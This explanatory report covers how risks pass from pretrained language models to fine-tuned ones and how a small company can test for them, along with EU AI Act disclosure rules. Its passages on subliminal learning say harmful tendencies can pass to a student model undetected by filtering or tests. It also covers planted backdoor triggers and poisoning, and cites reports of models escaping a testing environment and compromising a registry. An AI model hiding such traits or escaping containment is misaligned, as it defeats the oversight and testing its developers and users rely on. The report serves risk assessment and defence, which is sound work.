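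*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence that biases carry over from pretrained to fine-tuned models. The researchers trained a correction that reduced bias in Llama and Mistral models without instruction training, then applied it to the instruction-trained versions. It also reduced bias in those versions, with only a small loss of language ability, which suggests that instruction training had not replaced the original bias with a new one. The researchers also claim that ordinary fine-tuning can't change such biases, but other results contradict this.

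*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on different datasets to detect sentiment in Bengali text. One pretrained model consistently favoured sentences about men when fine-tuned on 13 of the datasets, but its bias shifted towards women with others. The bias of a model pretrained specifically on Bengali was easier to shift than that of a multilingual model.

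Results for images are also mixed. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text, and did not find that bias transferred consistently. CLIP models with different biases became more alike after further training. The researchers suspect this happened because developers often attach CLIP to a language model whose weights they keep fixed, so every version adapts to the same language model. If they are right, someone worried about bias in such a system should check the documentation for both the language model and the image model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes bias transfer as the usual pattern and cites one study that found it in image models.

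Bias seems most likely to persist when fine-tuning is broad and leaves the model's main associations alone, as instruction training does. It is less predictable when the fine-tuning data are themselves strongly biased. Nobody can test for every possible bias, so it helps developers to know the parent model, because they can look up its known biases and test for those first. But even if the parent model has no known biases, the fine-tuning data may have added some.

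### Traits that pass through a teacher's answers

In 2026, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model can take on a teacher model's preferences from text that has nothing to do with them. This is harder to see than wrong drug doses in the teacher's answers, which a pharmacist could spot by reading the student's training data.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models anyone can download. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal or public figure, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After removing any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, they trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. A second copy learned from lists by a teacher with no special preference.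 They then asked both students to name a favourite.

In one case, the student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the ordinary Qwen student. Inspecting the data would not have revealed the teacher's preference. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it did barely better than guessing.

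However, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral AI's Ministral, and nobody knows why. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Teachers that produced chess moves instead of numbers also passed on their preferences, but less strongly.

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love pandas shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for pandas. In a model with different weights, the same shift would have a different effect.

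Cloud and colleagues also found that harmful tendencies, as well as harmless traits such as a favourite animal, could pass to a student model in this way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that neither filtering the data nor testing the model's behaviour reliably catches such harmful tendencies. It proposes a method that can identify a transmitted trait without anyone specifying the trait in advance.

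A developer who fine-tunes on text generated by another model needs to know both where the starting weights came from and which model, the "teacher", wrote the text. If the two models share a starting point, a known problem in the teacher is a reason to test the fine-tuned model for it, even if the training text looks harmless. Hugging Face's base model field would not identify the teacher.

### Planted and shared flaws

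Fine-tuning may also fail to remove a flaw deliberately planted in the parent model. An accidental weakness in a popular parent may likewise be present in many of its derivatives. Developers who know which parent a model came from can act on published warnings about it, but this knowledge doesn't protect them from flaws that nobody has reported.

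## What a developer's own tests can establish

A parent model's safety results may no longer hold after fine-tuning, so a downstream developer has to test the new model. Gao and colleagues interviewed one developer who did this by asking a few random questions. How much such a test can establish depends mainly on the number of questions and how the developer chooses them.

Suppose a small company sells electric heaters and cookers online. Its two developers want to fine-tune an open-weight model to answer customers' messages.

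### Deciding what counts as a failure

The developers first define the model's use. It will answer customers' questions about orders, returns and faults in English and Spanish, and nobody will check its replies first. They then list who could be harmed and how. A customer who follows bad repair advice could get an electric shock, someone could trick the model into revealing another customer's address, and Spanish speakers could get worse answers than English speakers.

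IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends starting from common uses. One of its examples is CREX, a startup that produces carbon emissions reports for hotels. CREX didn't know where to begin, so it listed how people would use its product and what could go wrong. It decided that its main risk was incorrect emissions figures, followed by people manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions and by leaks of customer data.

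The company also needs to decide how many failures it will accept. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing firms, notes that people tolerate more errors from a customer service chatbot than from a clinical tool. Tolerance also varies between the chatbot's own failures. The company can accept some clumsy answers about delivery times, but not advice to bypass a heater's safety switch, so it sets a separate limit for each kind of failure. It does this before running any tests so that it isn't tempted to adjust the limits to fit the results.

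### Questions for the model card

The developers write down their questions before they look at any models. They also decide what to do if a model card doesn't answer a question, based on whether they could find the answer themselves.

| Question | If the card doesn't answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the licences of the model and its parents allow this use? | Reject the model |
| Which version of which base model does it come from? | Reject the model |
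| Did the training data include private records? | Prefer a model whose publisher describes the data |
| How well does it work in Spanish? | Test it |
| How often does it give dangerous advice or reveal private details? | Test it |
| What did the publisher leave untested? | Ask the publisher, and record "unknown" if there is no reply |

Developers could answer several of these questions with a completed safety card like the one Chae and colleagues propose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries similarly advise organisations to look for models whose publishers are open about training data, safety evaluations and bias testing.

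The company finds three candidates and rejects one, a popular customer-service model, because its model card doesn't list a base model. The other two are a large model from a well-known developer and a smaller one with a fuller description of its training data. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to start with smaller, open models and test them on the task at hand, because public benchmarks are not enough. This advice also suits a small company, since smaller models usually cost less to test repeatedly.

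### A detector that suits one setting and fails in another

The company also wants a model to filter out abusive messages before they reach its staff. Several ready-made detectors are labelled as finding "toxic", "offensive" or "hateful" text, but Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues concluded in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (2025) that users can't assume a detector's label accurately describes what it finds.

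The researchers studied labels like those used to train three popular detectors, including Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. The labels covered 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five paid workers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic, using a written definition of each term. The researchers then noted features such as sarcasm, threats and insults in 909 of the comments and checked which features predicted the workers' labels.

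Insults and name-calling predicted all three labels. Sarcasm and threats predicted "toxic", although neither is part of the definition of toxicity. The workers often disagreed, with agreement scores below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Social scientists usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

A detector trained on such labels might work reasonably well on political arguments and badly on customer support. It might block a customer who calls a broken heater "a useless piece of junk" and let through a polite message asking a named employee where she lives. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues did not run the detectors in new settings, so their study helps explain how such failures could happen but does not measure how often they do.

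The researchers suggest that anyone reusing a detector should find out how its makers defined the harm, whether its data labellers saw that definition, and how they were told to interpret vague terms. For example, the labellers for the offensive-language detector had no definition of "offensive". The researchers combined these questions into a decision tree, but had not yet tested whether it helps people choose a detector. The company can also run the detector on a few hundred old customer messages and read the ones it blocks, along with a sample of those it lets through.

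### Checking the files

Before loading either of the remaining candidates, the developers make three checks, which should take minutes:

1. They choose weights in Safetensors or another safe format. This protects them only from code hidden in the weights file, so they also read any scripts that come with the model, or refuse to run them.
2. They download one fixed version and keep a copy. A publisher can replace the files in a repository without changing the model's name, and the company's test results would not apply to the replacement.
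3. They verify the publisher's signature. Few publishers sign their models, so the developers may have to compare the file's hash with one that the publisher has posted somewhere other than the registry.

The hash should come from a source other than the registry, because an attacker who broke into the registry could replace both the file and the hash. Registries get attacked, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform.

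The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends similar checks and advises organisations to keep an internal list of the versions they have tested and approved. It also points out that a matching hash or signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since the publisher released it. If the publisher's training data contained something malicious, the file would still pass.

### How much a clean result proves

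The developers now test both candidates on old messages about faulty appliances, and count how often each gives dangerous advice. Suppose a model gives none in its first 20 answers. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n random, independent messages is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

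| Messages with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 20 good answers, the model could still be giving dangerous advice in one answer out of seven. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 10% to 6% for the narrow topic and 3% to 1.5% for the wide one. Tests of that size are enough to find common faults, but the company wants stronger evidence about electric shocks, so it uses 300 messages.

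The formula works only if the messages are a random sample of the ones the model will receive. If the developers write the messages themselves, they will mostly test problems they have already thought of. The messages also have to be independent, so 30 messages reworded ten times each do not count as 300.

If the grader misses a fifth of the dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers after 300 apparently good ones is 1.25% instead of 1%. IMDA advises having human experts check a sample of the grades when another language model does the grading.

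Suppose the smaller candidate gives no dangerous advice in 300 answers, while the larger one twice tells a customer to open a heater that is still plugged in. Two equally safe models could easily differ by two failures, so this is weak evidence that the smaller model is safer. But the company had decided to accept no dangerous repair advice, so it rejects the larger model.

### The same tests before and after fine-tuning

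The company also writes 300 manipulative messages, in which a supposed customer asks for someone else's address, demands an unauthorised refund or tries to make the model insult people. It expects the model to fail on some of them. The results can show whether fine-tuning has made the model easier to manipulate, but not how often it will fail in use, because the messages are not a random sample of what customers send.

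The developers run this test on the unmodified model, fine-tune it on several thousand of the company's past replies, and run the test again. They use the same messages, instructions and settings, and the person grading the answers doesn't know which version produced them.

| | Passed after fine-tuning | Failed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 249 | 18 |
| Failed before | 3 | 30 |

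The model failed on 33 messages before fine-tuning (11%) and 48 afterwards (16%). To find out whether this could be chance, the developers use McNemar's test, which considers only the 21 messages where the result changed. If fine-tuning had made no difference overall, each of these would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 is:

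$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{21}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{21} \approx 0.0015$$

Fine-tuning therefore probably made the model easier to manipulate. The increase was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points.

If the developers had treated the two results as coming from separate sets of messages, p would have been about 0.07, and they might have dismissed the increase as chance. Some messages are much harder than others, so an unpaired test has to allow for the second set being harder by chance, which a paired test can rule out because both versions answered the same messages.

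Developers also need to test the original model themselves instead of relying on its published score. Stoltz and colleagues describe an attempt to replicate seven papers that reported better reasoning after further training. The attempt did not confirm the improvements, because the papers had understated the original models' scores. Differences in prompt wording or in how software reads the answers can cause such errors.

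The developers then read the 18 new failures. If most involve refunds, the past replies may have taught the model to agree to refunds too readily. The developers could remove some of those replies, or fine-tune the model less, and repeat the test. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 300 messages, they will no longer learn much from the test about how it handles other messages, so they should keep a separate set for testing the final version.

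Official guidance also calls for testing after fine-tuning. In its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to reassess risks after fine-tuning someone else's model and to verify that its safety controls still work. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change. The eight cyber security agencies added advice on performance testing in March 2026, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

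### A record for the next user

The company records the exact version and hash of the base model, which data it used for fine-tuning, and both sets of test results. It includes the increase from 33 failures to 48, how it responded, and the results for the final version. It also lists what it did not test, such as messages in languages other than English and Spanish. NIST recommends documenting how developers have adapted a pretrained model, and notes that access to the original version helps them work out which problems came from fine-tuning.

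If the company publishes the model, this record becomes the basis of its model card. Whoever later replaces the model will need the record either way, to know which tests to repeat.

### What the tests would miss

The company has good evidence about the problems it tested for, but four kinds of problem could easily escape it.

Developers who test a pretrained model still don't know what was in its pretraining data. They could try to extract private records, such as entries from a leaked customer list, but they don't know which names to try. Even if they found none, the data could still contain such records.

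Rare failures are also hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 messages, a 300-message test has a 97% chance of missing it. A company that receives 2,000 messages a week would get such an answer about every five weeks. IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but it would take about 92,000. With 10,000, a developer would have only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

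Testing more random messages may not reveal a planted flaw, like those in the BadNets models, if the trigger is an odd phrase that no ordinary customer would write. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that attackers can fine-tune existing models on poisoned data. Getting the model from a trustworthy source reduces this risk, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for anything unusual.

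People may also use the model in ways nobody thought to test. A customer might ask the heater company's chatbot whether a landlord has to repair the heating, and act on a wrong answer about the law. NIST warns that tests before release may not match real conditions.

The company can find some of these uses by asking people outside the team to try whatever they like. IMDA describes tests of CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp. The testers started with public collections of attacks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another, then added 386 messages that people had written for the service. These messages were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. The heater company could ask its support staff to write test messages, since they know what customers write.

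### What a small team can afford

The tests on messages about faults and manipulation produced 1,500 answers: 600 to compare the candidates, 300 from the manipulative messages before fine-tuning, and 600 afterwards. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 25 hours to grade them. If a language model graded them all, a person might need about four hours to check a tenth of the answers plus every apparent failure. Free software such as Project Moonshot, which IMDA recommends, can run many standard tests, but someone still has to write the tests about heaters.

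Official guidance on designing such tests is still developing. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

The experts at the Partnership on AI workshop said a model's original provider should have the main responsibility for evaluating its safety, with support from those who adapt it or build applications with it. They said these two groups should be responsible for safety measures tailored to a particular use, but acknowledged that such measures can be expensive for small organisations.

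A small company can reasonably rely on a well-documented supplier for much of the general testing. A large supplier can spread the cost of a thorough evaluation over thousands of customers. It also has the training data, so it can look for private records that its customers could not find. IMDA lets developers consider a supplier's test results when they judge how likely a risk is.

This argument depends on the documentation, not on how well known the supplier is. A supplier's tests are useful only if they cover the version and kind of use in question, and they become less informative once the customer fine-tunes the model.

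Instead of fine-tuning the model, the heater company could therefore consider having its software add the relevant pages of the product manual to each customer's message. The supplier's results would then still apply to the model's weights. The company could skip the comparison before and after fine-tuning, but it would still need its own tests of repair advice in English and Spanish, and NIST recommends reassessing risks after this kind of change too.

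## What laws and standards require developers to disclose

The heater company had only the information its supplier chose to publish. European Union law now requires some upstream developers to provide some of the information the company needed. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has separate rules for "general-purpose" models. Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops such a model and releases it under their own name.

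### What upstream developers owe those who build on their models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give separate documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

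The second duty matters most to downstream developers. *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum information providers must disclose, starting with the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and any acceptable use policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the architecture, input and output formats, instructions for use, and the type, origin and curation of the training data.

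These items would answer some of the heater company's questions, such as whether the intended use fits and roughly what the model was trained on. But the Commission's list for downstream developers doesn't include test results. The AI Office can find out how often a model gave dangerous answers in the provider's tests, but a company about to offer that model to customers may not be able to. Because the documentation must help downstream developers understand the model's "capabilities and limitations", a company could argue that a provider must disclose a serious weakness it knows about, though that is a weaker position than having a right to the test figures.

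Many pretrained models fall outside these rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Models with about a billion weights typically reach that threshold. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, however many calculations its training took. A detector that scores comments for toxicity wouldn't count either, although its errors can harm people.

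Under EU rules, uploading a model to a registry for the first time counts as putting it on the market, and the uploader, not the registry, is the provider. The rules also apply to developers outside the EU. They cover only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist may have no duties. Commercial activity can include supplying a model for free.

A downstream developer can become a model's provider without intending to. If an upstream developer outside the EU clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to document training it did not observe.

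Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Model Documentation Form* lists everything to record and marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. Providers should give downstream developers the items intended for them without being asked, but the authorities have to request theirs.

### The open-source exemption

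Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

The Act treats a model as already transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This reasoning is weak for risk assessment, because a downstream developer can't tell from the weights whether the training data included private records or whether a safety test was skipped. The European Commission accepts that an open-source release may reveal little about the training data, which is why developers must still publish a summary of that data.

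The conditions are strict, however. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the publisher can't charge for it. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or adds restrictions once a product has a certain number of users. Safety-related limits on use are acceptable if they are proportionate.

It can be hard to tell whether a licence qualifies a model for the open-source exemption. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi, for example, requires very widely used products to display the Kimi name. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the author but rejects restrictions triggered by user numbers, and this requirement falls into both categories. Most models on Hugging Face clearly don't qualify, because they have no licence at all.

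### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, a modified model may count as a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. In the European Commission's view, whoever modified the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

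A common estimate of training compute for a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in training, counting repeats. Suppose the heater company's base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The company fine-tunes the model on 5,000 past replies of 300 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 4.5 million tokens and about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations. It is below the threshold by a factor of about a million. To reach it, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

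If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other model. In this example, the fixed threshold is only about a seventh of the one based on the original compute. A developer whose modification took 10<sup>23</sup> calculations would therefore be a provider if the original figure was unknown, but not if it was published.

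Few developers will come near either threshold, but Cursor may have passed the one set at a third of the original model's compute. Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used to build Composer 2. If he is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or about nine times the threshold.

Even a developer who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* limits the code's commitments in the same way. The new provider of a modified model with systemic risk, however, also takes on the extra duties for such models, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

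The Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it easily, and a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. But compute is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost, as Qi and colleagues' experiment with everyday requests showed. Someone could remove nearly all of a model's refusals with far less compute than the threshold. Because the threshold is only a rough test, the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

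### High-risk systems and current dates

Stronger duties to share information will apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, rewrote some of these duties. Anyone who turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it, and the original provider must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes", which is close to what a risk assessment needs. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many companies will probably do so in their terms.

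Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. The exception for open-source tools and components doesn't cover general-purpose models. A small recruitment firm seems unlikely to get such an agreement from a large company whose model it has downloaded.

The amendment made breaches of both duties punishable by fines, but it also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

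| Who | Must inform | About what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model, unless exempt | Companies that build systems on it | Intended tasks, use policy, technical details, training data | August 2025 |
| The same provider | AI Office, on request | Full technical documentation, including test results | August 2025 |
| Every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source ones | The public | Summary of training content | August 2025 |
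| Supplier of a model for a high-risk system | The system's maker | Whatever the maker needs to comply | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Original provider of a system that someone else makes high-risk | The new provider | Known limitations and failure modes, among other things | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The later date in the last two rows applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

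The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer who picks an older model may have to wait for its documentation.

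The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that have built a system on a model report the model's provider for breaking the rules. A complaint about missing documentation would fail if the open-source exemption applied.

### Few Hugging Face pages mention the Act

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that the Act has affected Hugging Face. They collected about 4.2 million cards, over a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages from the public pages of models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched these for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two people independently sorted the matches into categories, with very high agreement (kappa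 = 0.93).

Most of the matches were false, including 1,400 for "AIA" alone, many because it is also the language code for Arosi. Removing false matches and non-English text left 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or 0.033% of the total. Of these, 1,012 were for models, or about one model card in 2,000.

About 94% of those model cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some publishers said that their model complied, and others said that users were responsible for compliance. The researchers concluded that these statements focus on who is responsible rather than how to comply. A downstream developer would learn almost nothing about risk from them.

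Only 41 discussions mentioned the Act. In 15 of them, someone alleged a violation, but one user had started ten of these, and other people reported that user for spam in three. The Act had at least one concrete effect. The publisher of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew support for both models, partly to prepare for the Act.

The 0.033% isn't a compliance rate, because a publisher can describe a model's training data without naming the law that requires it, and large companies may send documentation directly to customers or put it on their own websites. Most of the models on Hugging Face are probably small fine-tunes whose publishers have no duties under Article 53. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that others may be relying on the open-source exemption, sometimes wrongly. Still, the figure shows that a year after the duties began, there was little sign of them where most developers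 look for models. A better test would compare the cards of general-purpose models from before and after August 2025 to see whether providers now disclose more.

### Should the law regulate downstream developers directly?

The Commission set the threshold so high that the rules for providers don't apply to nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examined that choice in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* a few months before the Commission made it. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, by fine-tuning it or building software around it that extends its abilities.

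Proponents of regulating downstream developers argue that modifying a model can make it more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards. Either can happen unintentionally. If an upstream developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and someone else can undo that training, rules that apply only to the upstream developer achieve little. Upstream developers also can't predict every modification.

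The arguments against regulating downstream developers are mostly practical. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, work all over the world, and are growing in number. The same rules would not suit all of them, and small developers would find compliance hardest. Many also lack the information about the original model needed to assess their changes. The heater company, for example, could test its model if a law required it to, but it could not find out what was in the pretraining data.

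Williams and colleagues compare three approaches:

- Regulate some downstream developers. The law would apply only to those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and might require them to test for dangerous new abilities and report incidents.
- Make upstream developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification, for example by adding safeguards or restricting which changes customers can make. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but regulators could not step in directly if the safeguards failed, and cautious companies might block useful changes.
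- Pass no new rules, but issue voluntary guidance and clarify when downstream developers are liable for harm. This costs least and may not be enough.

They recommend voluntary guidance now, and rules on modification whenever governments regulate upstream developers. They also recommend that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate a few of them if they can still increase risk too much.

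The second approach works much better for models behind an API than for downloadable ones. A company that fine-tunes a model on its supplier's servers can do only what the supplier permits, but nobody can restrict changes to weights already on someone else's computer. Liability is hard to establish because a victim would have to show which developer caused the fault, and incident reports rarely contain enough information for that.

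The objection about numbers is much stronger against compulsory testing than against a duty to disclose. Grading the heater company's answers by hand would take 25 hours, and few volunteers would do that for every model they upload. Someone who publishes a derivative would need only a few minutes to name its parent and say whether they had repeated the parent's safety tests. The next developer would then know where to look and what to test, although the disclosure would not make the derivative any safer.

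### Standards for bills of materials

Software could check such facts automatically if derivatives came with them in a standard format. The two main formats for an AI bill of materials are SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software. The AI Act requires neither, and the practitioners surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues expected resistance to making SPDX's AI profile compulsory.

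Both have fields that bear on risk:

| Question | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| What are the model's weaknesses? | Limitations | Technical limitations |
| How did it perform in tests? | Metrics | Performance metrics, which can be separate for each group |
| Whom might it harm? | A risk level: low, medium, high or serious | Ethical considerations, and fairness assessments that name groups at risk |
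| What did it learn from? | Linked datasets, with known biases and any sensitive personal data | Linked datasets, with any sensitive data |
| What is it made from? | Links to other models | A list of ancestors |

CycloneDX comes closer to the original idea of a model card because publishers can report results for different groups. SPDX's risk level is easy for software to read but doesn't show which tests led to it. Unlike many model cards, SPDX lets publishers answer "yes", "no" or "no assertion" on whether a model's training used sensitive personal data, so developers can tell whether a publisher reported that none was used or didn't answer.

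Neither format produces new information about a model. The OWASP generator that Erfan and colleagues used can only rearrange what is already on the model's Hugging Face page. If a publisher never tested a medical model on questions about children, the generator can leave the limitations field empty or copy a general warning into it, but it can't detect that the model gets children's doses wrong. Someone has to run the test to learn that. Other information, such as which files went into the training data, was available once but is lost if nobody wrote it down.

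Recording facts as they arise would help with the second problem. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool called AIBoMGen that runs during training, records the datasets and software used, and signs the record so that others can detect later changes. Only upstream developers can use such a tool, and they must set it up before training starts. The signed record shows which dataset the developer used, but not whether it contained a leaked customer list.

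### Restricting models by country of origin

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models that drew on documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker. As Smalley reported, they called companies' growing use of these models a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted more American open models and an AI bill of materials.

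The best argument for such a rule is that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a planted flaw. A developer who fears sabotage by a foreign government can at least find out who published the model and avoid publishers that a hostile government could pressure. Acting early also avoids a slow replacement like the one DoorDash expected.

But developers can learn little about most inherited risks from a model's country of origin. Biased output, private training data and weak refusals occur in models from every country, and a developer who switches to an American model with a thinner model card may know less than before. Chae and colleagues did find relatively few safety terms on the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, but this isn't evidence about Chinese models in general. It is a reason to ask Alibaba for better documentation, or to prefer a publisher that provides it. Some fears about Chinese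 AI services also don't apply to downloaded weights, because a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send data to the model's developer.

The rule would also be hard to apply, because a model's origin is often unclear. Composer 2, for instance, was an American product built on a Chinese model. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an American fine-tune of Qwen counts as Chinese. They would also have to decide whether an American model trained on Qwen's answers counts as Chinese, even though its weights may hold no trace of Qwen.

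A defence contractor worried about sabotage can therefore reasonably consider a model's origin, but in other settings origin is a poor substitute for a risk assessment. Even the contractor would need a reliable record of the model's lineage. This means the chairs' restriction depends on their less prominent request for a bill of materials, and on upstream developers having the information to complete it.
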